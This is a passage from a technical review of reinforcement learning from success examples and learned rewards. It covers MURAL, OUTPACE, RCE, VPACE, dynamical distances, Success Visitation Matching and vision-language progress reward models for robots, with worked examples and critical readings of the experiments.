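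MURAL learned faster than VICE and the learned distances, and often reached a higher final success rate than most of the alternatives. It clearly outperformed the methods that only sought novelty, and did about as well as the Euclidean reward or better. Some of the other methods appeared to make progress when Li and colleagues plotted the remaining distance to the goal, but their success rates showed that many had stopped at a local optimum.

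The comparison with VICE plus exact counts is the most informative, because that agent also had a success classifier and a bonus for new states, but as separate terms. Its classifier could still reward it for moving to the wrong side of a wall, and the bonus had to be large enough to outweigh that reward. MURAL combines both in a single classifier score, so repeated visits to a dead end lower the classifier's estimate there.

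An ablation supports this explanation. Li and colleagues removed the success examples from the CNML data, so that CNML measured only novelty, and added its output to a standard classifier's score. The agent performed poorly. Taking one gradient step without meta-training also gave much worse results, so the speed-up depends on the practice tasks.

### Exploration and direction

To test MURAL when similarity between inputs is useless, Li and colleagues divided the zigzag maze into a 16-by-16 grid and scrambled the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar inputs. According to the counting theorem, the reward should still favour rarely visited cells. MURAL solved the shuffled maze in most runs, while VICE did not solve it. But MURAL did better in the original maze, so it also benefits from meaningful coordinates.

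In the ball-lifting task, that benefit comes from how the reward changes with the ball's position. MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the average position of the ball in the success examples, even at heights the ball had never reached, while the standard classifier's reward had a sharp boundary. No wall separates the table from the target, so a reward that rises as the ball gets closer to the target is a good guide.

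A two-sided maze tested whether an agent would explore beyond its success examples. The agent started in the middle, and its five success examples were at the far left. Five regions on the right, closer to the start, gave a sparse reward but were not included in the examples. VICE went left and got stuck near the bottom left corner. MURAL also went left at first but kept exploring in both directions, found the rewards on the right, and then concentrated on that side because those rewards were easier to reach. An agent given only the sparse reward generally could not find any of the goals.

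This is useful if the examples are incomplete and the environment can supply the missing reward. In the usual setting, the examples are the only definition of the task, so the agent would waste any time it spent on the right. An agent that earns reward for visiting unfamiliar states will also try things the user never wanted, which matters more for a robot arm than for a point in a maze.

Li and colleagues report that MURAL had visited only about 70 per cent of a maze's state space at convergence, and they take this as a sign that it explores selectively. The figure is hard to interpret on its own because they compared it with the coverage of VICE, which got stuck and so explored much less, and not with an agent that explores purely by counting visits. Such an agent might also reach the goal before it had seen everything. The ablation without success examples is better evidence that MURAL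 does more than count.

### What the comparisons leave open

The Euclidean baseline uses a single distance, whereas the brick-stacking reward that Popov and colleagues wrote, for example, had five terms. Beating this baseline in arm tasks or a maze does not show that a learned reward can match a carefully designed one. Li and colleagues say that the hand-designed reward would probably improve with enough knowledge of the task.

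MURAL also received some of that knowledge through its inputs. In six tasks the classifier used the full state, made up of measurements such as coordinates and joint positions. In the robot hand task it received only the object's position. VICE had the same restricted input, so the comparison was fair, but someone had to decide that the object's position mattered and the hand's pose did not. With the full state as input, the classifier could have treated a new hand pose as progress.

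A related problem is that weighting by distance reintroduces the Euclidean distance that fails in mazes. Here the distance limits which data influence a score and doesn't reward closeness to the goal. Whether that is safe depends on $\lambda$. In the corridor, the start and the goal are 2 units apart. With $\lambda=0.5$, a success example at the goal has a weight of 0.0001 when the program scores the start. With $\lambda=2$, its weight is 0.1, so the example can influence the score through the wall.

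Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task from two to four candidate values, using 0.5 for the zigzag maze, 0.25 for the door and 1 for the ant. They also tuned the baselines for each task. A good value of $\lambda$ depends on the thickness of the walls and on the units. In the door task, the state combines the gripper's position with the door's angle in radians, and the formula adds differences in the two as if they had the same units. A user with a new task would need a way to choose $\lambda$ before knowing what successful training looks like.

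*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) criticises learning from success examples more broadly. It argues that such methods often optimise something close to a sparse reward, which becomes harder as tasks grow longer, and that they assume the task is to reach a goal state. The study compared 200 preference answers with 200 success examples in two simple environments, one of them a sparse task in which a point had to get past a barrier, and concluded that preferences had the advantage. It did not test MURAL, which scores unfamiliar states at 0.5 and so gives the agent feedback long before it succeeds. The objection about goal states does apply to MURAL, because it scores single states.

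### Choosing practice goals with OUTPACE

CNML can also be used to choose what the agent practises. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) introduced OUTPACE, a method that sets the agent a curriculum, or series of intermediate goals, that moves gradually towards the success examples. The reward for reaching a goal comes from a different model, which estimates distance in time steps.

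Let $p$ be the CNML success probability of a state. OUTPACE measures uncertainty as $1-|1-2p|$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1. Using this measure alone would keep the agent at the edge of the explored area and never draw it to the goal. OUTPACE therefore adds $4(p-0.5)$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. The total is $2p$ below 0.5, and above 0.5 it is $(2-2p)+(4p-2)$, which is also $2p$. With these settings, choosing uncertain states with a preference for success is the same as choosing the states with the highest $p$, which MURAL uses as its reward.

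A second term corrects for errors in the approximation. Cho and colleagues found that the meta-learned version of CNML sometimes gave scores near 0.5 to states around the start or on the borders of areas the agent had already explored. They therefore trained a function $f$ that rises with the number of steps from the start and changes by at most about 1 per step. For each success example, OUTPACE picks a state $s$ that the agent has already reached and that makes

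$$-\log p(s)-L\,f(s)$$

as small as possible. In the mazes, $L$ is 0.02. A state 100 steps farther from the start than another can therefore gain an advantage of up to 2. If a familiar state near the start and a state at the real frontier both score 0.5, the second term makes OUTPACE choose the one at the frontier.

Neither term worked well alone. With only CNML, the practice goals jumped between separate parts of the maze. With only the step estimate, they could get stuck at local peaks in the estimate, because it is learned from places the agent has been.

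The tests covered three mazes for a moving point, the ant in a U-shaped maze, and two tasks in which an arm moved a peg, with five runs each. OUTPACE was the only method whose practice goals moved steadily towards the success examples in all six tasks. The seven other methods also choose practice goals, and several measure progress by straight-line distance. Most learned from the sparse reward, while OUTPACE had its own graded one. OUTPACE did consistently worse when given the sparse reward, so part of its lead comes from its reward rather than its choice of goals. The researchers also name the meta-learned classifier's computing time as a drawback.

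### Several goals, more dimensions and images

Later work from the same laboratory in Seoul identified two weaknesses in OUTPACE. First, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Diversify & Conquer* that when the success examples lie in different places, OUTPACE's practice goals collapse towards a single direction. Once the agent has explored far along one branch, the states there have the largest step counts, so the term that favours distant states keeps choosing them.

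Their new method, D2C, replaces CNML with a network that has several outputs, usually two. Training fits every output to the labelled data and makes the outputs statistically independent on states drawn at random from the whole state space. The outputs therefore agree on familiar states. On an unfamiliar state, one may be close to 1 and the other close to 0, so their average is about 0.5, as with CNML, but computing it takes only one pass through the network. D2C also gives the classifier a particular goal as input, so success at one example does not reduce the incentive to reach the others.

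D2C uses this average both as the reward and to choose practice goals, and Cho and colleagues tested what each use contributes. Replacing the average with a sparse reward hurt performance in the task with more complicated dynamics. Removing the practice goals while keeping the reward hurt performance in the spiral maze. This suggests that an uncertainty-aware reward alone may not be enough in a difficult maze, although MURAL solved a spiral maze with its own uncertainty-aware reward. D2C beat OUTPACE and the other methods in six simulated environments with several goals each, but Cho and colleagues expect difficulty scaling it to images because training adds small random noise to the goals.

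The second weakness is dependence on a few well-chosen coordinates. OUTPACE measured goals by the position of the agent or the object. In *CQM*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) removed this help from every method they compared, so a goal had 6 numbers for the moving point and 29 for the ant. OUTPACE then performed much worse. Lee and colleagues say that uncertainty from meta-learned classifiers, which both MURAL and OUTPACE use, becomes less effective for identifying unexplored areas as the number of dimensions grows. Their experiments support this only for OUTPACE.

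They also tested two mazes with images of 64 by 64 pixels, one seen from above and one from the agent's point of view. OUTPACE could not use images directly, so they gave it an extra network to compress them. Their own method, CQM, compresses each observation into one of 128 learned codes, counts how often recent episodes have produced each code, and treats codes with low counts as uncertain. This is the same counting that CNML does in a table, with codes in place of cells. CQM was about as efficient with images as with measurements in one of the mazes, and it was the only one of the ten methods in the study that continued to perform well as the dimension grew. However, it learns from a sparse reward, so the user has to define a threshold for success.

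All of these experiments were in simulation, with four or five runs per method. None of the three Seoul studies used MURAL as a baseline, and most of the people who found OUTPACE's weaknesses had designed it and were proposing a replacement.

### What real robots use instead

Robot systems that use success classifiers have trained them in the ordinary way. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes a classifier made of a small network on top of pretrained image features. The researchers trained it for 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss. In 2026 Johannsmeier and Narang used a similar design, but trained a separate classifier for each task because an inserted peg looks very different from an inserted memory module.

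CNML would add little to such a system as it stands. The threshold of 0.85 turns a score of 0.5 for an unfamiliar state into a reward of zero, which removes the incentive to explore. This is probably an advantage when there are demonstrations and an operator is watching, since an unfamiliar pose is more likely to be a mistake than a step towards the goal. CNML would be more useful for a robot that has to work out how to reach the goal from a set of photographs. Li and colleagues left testing this on real hardware to future work, and the difficulties with images in simulation suggest that CNML would need a better measure of similarity than the distance between raw inputs.

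## Learning how likely or how far away success is

The success classifiers described so far score the agent's current state, so they label a state halfway to the goal a failure even if the agent is about to succeed. Other methods predict how likely the agent is to succeed later, or how many steps away success is. A perfect prediction of this kind would be as good as the optimal value function, which is the ideal potential for shaping. But the agent has to learn this prediction from its own experience, which at first contains no successes.

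### Classifying future success

Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict the quantity they use as the agent's objective, the probability of being in a successful state at a random future moment:

$$p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{\Delta=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\Delta\,\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[p(e_{t+\Delta}=1\mid s_{t+\Delta})\bigr].$$

If the agent reaches the goal after $k$ steps and stays there, this probability is $\gamma^k$. For the eight-move walk through the U-shaped corridor, it is 0.43 at a discount factor of 0.9.

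Their method is called recursive classification of examples (RCE). The classifier has to separate state–action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random from all experience. The first group has a total weight of $p(e_{t+}=1)$, the overall probability of future success, and the second has a weight of 1. With these weights, the odds of an ideal classifier equal the probability the agent needs:

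$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a).$$

An output of 0.3, for example, means a 43 per cent chance of future success. An ideal classifier never outputs more than 0.5, where the odds are 1.

Training should maximise

$$p(e_{t+}=1)\,\mathbb E_{\text{lead to success}}[\log C]+\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[\log(1-C)],$$

but nobody can sample the first group without already knowing which pairs lead to success. Eysenbach and colleagues get around this in three steps:

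1. By Bayes' rule, they replace the average over the first group with an average over all pairs, each weighted by its own probability of future success.
2. They split that probability into a part for success now, $(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$, and a part for success later, which is $\gamma$ times the same probability at the next step.
3. They estimate the first part from the success examples and the second from the classifier's own odds at the next step, $w$.

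The result has three terms:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\text{examples}}[\log C]+\mathbb E_{\text{transitions}}\bigl[\gamma w\log C+\log(1-C)\bigr].$$

The first term raises the output for success examples, and the third lowers it for everything the agent has done. The second raises it again for steps that lead to promising states. For each stored step, the last two terms amount to an ordinary cross-entropy loss with weight $1+\gamma w$ and the soft label

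$$y=\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}.$$

Suppose the corridor agent moves from (2,2) to (1,2), next to the goal. The classifier gives this move 0.10 and the next move 0.40. The odds at the next step are $w=0.4/0.6=0.67$, so $\gamma w$ is 0.6, the label is $0.6/1.6=0.375$ and the weight is 1.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds is $1.6\times(0.10-0.375)=-0.44$, so one gradient step of size 1 raises the output from 0.10 to about 0.15. If the next step's odds stay the same, repeated updates bring the output to 0.375. The odds for this move are then 0.6, which is the required 0.9 times the odds one step later.

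The policy chooses actions with a high $C$, so the method needs no separate reward model. In the tabular setting, RCE has the same convergence guarantee as ordinary value learning with the reward $(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$.

The outputs are not true probabilities, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are poorly calibrated. One reason is that the final loss leaves out the overall share of successes, which belongs in the first term but is unknown. Suppose all the examples and 1 per cent of the agent's stored steps lie in the goal cell. The odds at the goal then settle at 100 instead of 1, and the output at 0.99. A constant factor does not change which policy is best. But if the goal's share of the stored steps rises to half, the odds fall to 2, much as a success loses score under VICE.

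### What the experiments showed

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated tasks, with 200 success examples each. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box and move an object between bins. A simulated hand had to open a door and hammer in a nail. The baselines included VICE, two positive-unlabelled methods and SQIL, an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to the agent's own steps.

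RCE did best on every task, and no baseline made any progress on hammering or on moving the object between bins. SQIL made progress only on the two easiest tasks. The study reports returns, such as how far the drawer moved, rather than success rates. RCE trains two classifiers and normally uses the lower of their predictions, but on the bin task these were too small, so the researchers used the higher one.

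With camera images, RCE learned to reach for objects and was the only method to make progress on clearing an object off a table. All the methods failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks.

The ablations show what RCE depends on:

- Opening the drawer needed only 1 success example and pushing needed 20.
- Discount factors from 0.95 to 0.998 worked about equally well, while 0.9 and 0.999 were worse.
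- States from the middle of expert demonstrations, used as if they were successes, made RCE fail.
- Looking further ahead helped greatly with pushing and the drawer. The label is then the average of one based on the next step and one based on the state ten steps later.

The last of these may explain much of RCE's lead, because the SQIL baseline did not look ten steps ahead. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, repeated the comparison with the original code but gave SQIL the same look-ahead, and the two methods performed almost identically. SQIL did even better with its original squared-error loss, which the 2021 comparison had replaced with cross-entropy. Ablett and colleagues built their own method on SQIL, so they were not neutral, but the result suggests that RCE's special labels and weights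 matter less than the original study implied.

They also looked at how their own policies earned high returns in the hand tasks. In the standard version of the simulator, the hand threw the hammer and struck the door handle without grasping it. These movements would almost certainly damage real equipment. A high return on the hammer task therefore does not prove that a robot has learned to use a hammer, though the original RCE policies may have behaved differently.

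### When nobody knows how often the user was there

RCE's third step relies on the assumption from the first section that the user visited each state as often as the agent did. That assumption fails in the earlier example, where the user and the robot tidy different shelves.

The worst-case version assumes nothing about the user's visits. An imaginary adversary chooses the visit frequencies $p_U(s)$ that make the policy look worst, and the agent maximises what remains. Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the share of time the policy spends in state $s$ and $\rho_E(s)$ the state's share of the examples. The adversary's best choice is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_\pi(s)\rho_E(s)}$. States that the policy visits often then look common for the user too, so the examples there count for less. Apart from a constant, the agent's score becomes

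$$\Bigl(\sum_s\sqrt{\rho_\pi(s)\,\rho_E(s)}\Bigr)^2.$$

Maximising this score is the same as minimising the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions, $\sum_s(\sqrt{\rho_\pi(s)}-\sqrt{\rho_E(s)})^2$.

Suppose half the examples show objects on a high shelf and half on a low one. The robot always succeeds with the low shelf but only half the time with the high one. If it uses only the low shelf, it scores 0.5. It gets its best score, 0.75, by trying the high shelf a third of the time, but then it succeeds in only 83 per cent of attempts instead of 100. Trying both shelves is a sensible precaution if the low-shelf examples might be mislabelled, but it wastes attempts if either shelf will do. As in VICE, the robot is trained to match the examples, but with a different measure of the mismatch.

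Ordinary RCE can end up behaving the same way. In a test with two groups of success examples on a 2D plane, an agent trained on a fixed, evenly spread dataset went straight to the nearer group. When the agent kept collecting data with its current policy, it ended up visiting both, because states it visits often become common in the data and their scores fall. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a link between this process and the worst-case version, but they call the result weak. It assumes that some policy can match the distribution of examples, which usually means spending every step in a successful state, and they do not prove that training reaches such a policy. All their main experiments used the version that keeps collecting data.

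### Values higher than success itself

Methods that estimate a state's value from the next state's value can also spread errors between states. If the network overrates one unfamiliar state, it will also overrate the states leading to it. Ablett and colleagues observed this when they added auxiliary tasks to SQIL to improve exploration. The robot learned separate policies for reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, each from its own success examples, and switched between them during an episode. The more varied data helped at first, but performance later declined on the harder block-handling tasks.

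The agent assigned some states a higher value than the success examples, so the policy went to those states instead of the goal. In one, the agent was holding both blocks at once, and in another it had almost inserted the wrong block. This resembles classifier exploitation, but the error is in the value estimates, so even an accurate success classifier would not have prevented it.

Their remedy, VPACE, adds a penalty for values outside a plausible range:

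$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\max\bigl(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},0\bigr)^2+\max\bigl(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),0\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The upper limit $Q_{\max}$ is the average value of the success examples, and $Q_{\min}$ is the return from receiving the lowest reward forever. With $\lambda=10$, if the examples average 6 and another state has a value of 8, the penalty for that state is 40. A state whose value is below the limit gets no penalty. RCE does not need this penalty, because its soft labels for the agent's own steps are always below 1, which is the label for a success example.

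VPACE performed best on average across 19 simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The penalty mattered for difficult tasks such as stacking and inserting blocks, but made little difference to most of the simpler ones. Two existing ways of restraining value estimates led to no successes in the tasks where the researchers compared them. Performance on block insertion was only slightly worse with 100 examples per task than with 200, but much worse with 10.

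On a real arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. Each task and auxiliary task had 50 success examples, and collecting all of them took less than a minute. The robot received the position of the drawer or door from a printed marker, not from raw images. The user also had to choose the auxiliary tasks, much as Popov and colleagues divided brick stacking into stages, but supplied examples of each stage instead of choosing reward weights.

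### Counting the steps between states

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, predict how long the agent will take. The dynamical distance $d^\pi(s,s')$ is the average number of steps the policy $\pi$ takes from $s$ to $s'$ in runs that visit both in that order. To learn it, a network takes two states from the same run, $s_i$ and $s_j$, and predicts the number of steps between them:

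$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The agent then uses the negative of the predicted distance to the goal, $-d(s,g)$, as its reward, and training alternates between the distance function and the policy. In an S-shaped maze, when training runs started at random places, the learned distances reflected the routes around the walls. If the environment is deterministic and each stage of learning is perfect, the process is guaranteed to find the shortest route.

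The definition of dynamical distance leaves out runs that never reach the goal. Suppose one route takes two steps but works only one time in ten, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. Another takes three steps and always works. The dynamical distance is 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so an agent that minimises it picks the risky route. RCE's probabilities include the failures, so with a discount factor of 0.9 they are $0.1\times0.9^2=0.08$ for the risky route and $0.9^3=0.73$ for the safe one.

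Hartikainen and colleagues therefore add up the distances over the whole run, so that an agent stuck far from the goal keeps losing reward. This works only if the network assigns the dead end a large distance, but it has no runs from there to the goal to learn from. In a simulated valve-turning task, minimising the sum worked, whereas minimising the distance directly failed. The researchers say they do not fully understand why, since actions in that simulation always had the same result.

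A real robotic hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees from small camera images in eight hours. During the first four hours, a person answered ten questions, each time choosing the picture closest to the desired result from the final states of ten recent runs and the previous goal. The result was about as good as with a manually shaped reward or with VICE using 20 success images. Unlike VICE, the method didn't require anyone to arrange and photograph a finished scene.

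The method learned faster than the preference method of Christiano and colleagues on all but one of the simulated walking and running tasks, using 100 such choices compared with 750. A program made the choices by always picking the state farthest forward. The older method also used a less efficient learning algorithm, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from using distances.

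### Predicting whether the next step reaches the goal

Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, start from one desired state $g$ and ask which actions the agent probably took, given that it later reached $g$. Variational inference answers such a question approximately, by finding the closest match within a manageable family of distributions. Here each member of the family corresponds to a policy, so finding the best match is a reinforcement learning problem, and a reward follows from the mathematics. With a fixed discount factor, the value of an action is

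$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\log p(g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')],$$

where $p(g\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the very next state is $g$. The agent learns a model of its environment to estimate this probability.

The full method also learns the discount. If the standard discount is 0.99, the learned one is

$$q=\sigma\bigl(Q(s',a')-\log p(g\mid s,a)+\log 99\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the program never lets it exceed 0.99. Suppose $\log p(g\mid s,a)$ is 5 higher than the value of the next action. Then $q$ falls to 0.40, and the weight on the immediate term rises from 0.01 to 0.60. The discount also fell in states from which the agent could not recover, which effectively ended the episode there.

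Rudner and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, each with one fixed goal far from the start. It outperformed hindsight relabelling and two other methods on virtually all of them. The table shows the distance to the goal that remained after training, as a percentage of the distance at the beginning, averaged over four runs:

| Task | Full method | Crude fixed model | Fixed discount |
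|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a box | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 35 | 34 | 37 |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 19 | 15 | 53 |
| Opening a window | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Turning a faucet | 13 | 15 | 37 |

The learned discount clearly helped on the Fetch and faucet tasks, but the learned model made little difference. The crude model in the third column predicts that the next state will be near the current one, using a Laplace distribution, whose log-probability falls in proportion to the absolute difference in each coordinate. Up to scale and a constant, the reward is then minus the sum of the absolute coordinate differences from the goal, which is another distance reward that ignores walls.

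This slope comes from the spread the model assumes around its prediction. A perfectly accurate model would give the goal a probability of zero from every cell in the corridor except the goal and its neighbour, so the reward would be sparse. Rudner and colleagues note that, for a similar reason, a more flexible model would not necessarily produce a better policy.

### The corridor again

The next table compares these signals in the corridor. The third column gives the sum of coordinate differences. The fourth gives the average number of steps left for an agent that moves at random, if episodes end only at the goal. The last gives RCE's ideal success odds for an agent that takes the shortest route and stays at the goal.

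| Cell | Straight-line distance | Coordinate distance | Steps left, random policy | Success odds, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 2 | 2 | 144 | 0.43 |
| (1,0) | 2.24 | 3 | 140 | 0.48 |
| (2,0) | 2.83 | 4 | 132 | 0.53 |
| (3,0) | 3.61 | 5 | 120 | 0.59 |
| (3,1) | 3.16 | 4 | 104 | 0.66 |
| (3,2) | 3 | 3 | 84 | 0.73 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 2 | 60 | 0.81 |
| (1,2) | 1 | 1 | 32 | 0.90 |
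| (0,2), the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns improve with every correct move, even though the random policy's step counts are far too high. The coordinate distance, like the straight-line distance, gets worse for three moves. With the method of Rudner and colleagues, the agent still learns the value of walking around the wall once it has learned the whole route, but the early rewards favor moving in the wrong direction. Their box task does not show how serious this problem is, because the box evidently did not trap the agent, which learned slightly faster there with a plain distance reward than with their method.

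Learning step counts and success odds, however, requires runs that have reached the goal. Before the first success, no training pair for the dynamical distance ends at the goal, so the network can only extrapolate. A time limit also distorts the counts. If episodes last 20 moves, no recorded trip can take more than 20 steps, so the start will seem much closer to the goal than 144 steps.

RCE has a similar problem. When the agent pushes against the wall at the start, the classifier's odds there must equal 0.9 times themselves, so they must be zero. The same holds for any set of cells the agent never leaves. If the odds are stored in a table, they therefore shrink to zero everywhere the agent has been, and the agent again has only a sparse reward to learn from. A neural network may also give high odds to an unvisited cell that resembles the examples, and nothing corrects those odds until the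 agent goes there.

Hartikainen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing goals only from states the agent has already reached. The agent goes to the chosen state, then acts at random for the last tenth of the episode, which can take it a little further. In the corridor, a person would use their knowledge of the wall to pick (3,0) over the start, although (3,0) is farther from the goal in a straight line. In a version without a person, the program picks the state with the largest estimated distance from the start. That would lead the agent through the corridor, but in a branching maze it could just as well lead to the end of the wrong branch.

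The distances also go out of date as the policy changes, so the network trains only on recent data, between 10,000 and 100,000 steps depending on the task.

### Learning from the agent's successful runs

Once the agent has succeeded a few times, its own runs contain more information than the examples do. Success Visitation Matching (SVM), the method of Tsao and colleagues, uses the full course of each run. It requires a true outcome reward $r^{\text{out}}$, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, so a person or a simulator has to judge every episode. The complete reward is

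$$r(s,a)=r^{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat w^+(s,a)}{\hat w^-(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $\hat w^+$ and $\hat w^-$ are how common a state-action pair is in successful and failed runs, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If a pair is ten times as common in successes as in failures, the logarithm is 2.3. With $\lambda=0.05$, the value in most of the simulated experiments, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.115.

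In practice, a discriminator trained on equal numbers of steps from successful and failed runs estimates the ratio. The training loop looks like that of VICE, but a run counts as a failure only if it really failed, and new successes join the positive examples. When the researchers deliberately mixed successful runs into the negatives, learning slowed, and it slowed further as they mixed in more.

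They mainly used SVM to improve robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the starting policies succeeded between 1 and 55 per cent of the time. Training with SVM raised the average success rate above 80 per cent with both learning algorithms they tried. With one of them, SVM either needed at most half as many samples as the alternatives or reached a clearly higher success rate. On three further tasks, it reached about 90 per cent while the other rewards produced no improvement. It also roughly halved the number of steps that $\pi_0$, a large general-purpose robot model, needed to reach 90 per cent on four tasks.

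On a real robot arm, SVM succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at picking up a toy corn cob, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the outcome reward alone, the robot did not improve at the first two tasks. Each measurement comes from 20 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between learning and not learning.

In one setting, where the agent started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, SVM did no better than generative adversarial imitation learning, which doesn't use the outcome. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two discriminators had almost the same data, because a policy that never succeeds adds no successes to it. They also consider these tasks simple enough to learn what matters from a handful of successes.

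SVM doesn't help an agent before its first success. In the version used for the mathematical analysis, a state and action that the agent has never tried gets the lowest possible bonus, $-\lambda\beta$, whereas MURAL would score an unfamiliar state at 0.5. The low bonus keeps a partly competent robot close to what has worked. But in a maze where the agent has never reached the goal, SVM gives every step the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't guide the agent toward the goal.

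## Reward models trained across many robot tasks

A success classifier like those in *SERL* recognises one task, and each new task needs new labelled images. Since 2025, several groups have each trained a single vision-language model to score videos of many tasks. The user types an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and the model scores the robot's video against it. The user no longer has to supply success examples, but has to trust a model whose training data may not include the robot, the room or the task.

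### What goes in and what comes out

A single image is often ambiguous. If it shows a cup on a table, the robot may not have touched the cup yet, or may have just dropped it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that many models therefore take a video clip as input. Most models take the goal as text, which is easy to write but can leave out physical details that a goal image would show.

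These models' outputs mean different things. Suppose a robot has a firm grip on a cup and is halfway to the shelf. A success label would be "no", because the task is unfinished. A progress score might be 0.5. The probability of eventual success might be 0.9, if the robot rarely drops a cup it has gripped well.

Five recent models cover these possibilities:

- RoboReward, from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, gives a whole episode a progress score from 1 to 5.
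- Robometer takes eight frames and predicts progress and the probability that the task is complete at each one. Given two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better.
- TOPReward, from Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, asks an existing model whether the video completes the task and uses the probability of the answer "True".
- Event2Reward, from Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, predicts progress, with special training on setbacks.
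- eVTA0, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, predicts the probability of eventual success.

### Where the failures come from

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes learns little about when to give a low score. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successful demonstrations into examples of failure in two ways.

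The first way is counterfactual relabelling, which keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". One language model describes the video and plans how it should fall short of each new instruction, and a second writes an instruction for each score from 1 to 4. The first model then checks the results and rejects inconsistent sets. The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the task is done.

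With 7,337 policy runs that people had scored, this produced 45,072 training examples. Lee and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and correct scores on a test set that people had checked. The smaller of their two models was off by 0.85 levels. Training it without the cut videos raised the error to 1.08, and training it without either kind of artificial failure raised it to 1.45. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the correct scores were evenly spread.

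A failure example made by shortening a successful video still shows a competent robot, so it never includes a slipped grip or a cup knocked over. *Robometer* adds failed runs from real policies. Nobody has to score them, because the model only has to learn to rank a successful run above a failed run of the same task. The training data also include reversed videos, in which the robot appears to undo its work, and videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress is zero.

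The preference comparisons and failed runs both helped on robots and scenes outside the training data. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed runs added too.

### How the score enters reinforcement learning

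RoboReward gives one score at the end of each episode. The score reflects partial success but does not show which action helped. Scoring every step gives earlier feedback, but using those scores directly as the reward brings back the problem of hovering.

Nie and colleagues avoid this by using predicted progress $p$ as a potential, added to the true task reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

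With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that drops a cup receives a reward of -0.40 if the model sees progress fall from 0.6 to 0.2. But if the model mistakes the drop for an advance from 0.6 to 0.7, the robot receives 0.09. The true task reward can correct this mistake only later, once the robot has learned what dropping the cup leads to.

Wu and colleagues give the robot a reward of $p-1$ at every step, where $p$ is the probability of eventual success. Like the $\log p$ reward from a fixed classifier, this reward is never positive, so it does not favour long episodes. But if failure ends the episode, the robot may learn to fail quickly. The reward is also not a difference of potentials, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

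### Progress rewards against yes-or-no rewards

Lee and colleagues chose progress scores after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained a separate vision-language model to predict each of three kinds of label: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five levels. They then used each model's predictions as rewards to improve a policy that had learned from demonstrations, with three runs per reward.

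Both progress rewards did nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, and the learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse. The true signal was also yes-or-no, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. The likely reason is that mistakes distort a graded reward less. If the model mistakes a near miss for a success, a yes-or-no reward jumps from its minimum to its maximum, while a five-level reward rises from 4 to 5, only a quarter of its range.

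They also tested the larger RoboReward model on a real arm, on two tasks it had not been trained on. The starting policy had learned from a large set of demonstrations. Each figure comes from 20 trials:

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human yes-or-no verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

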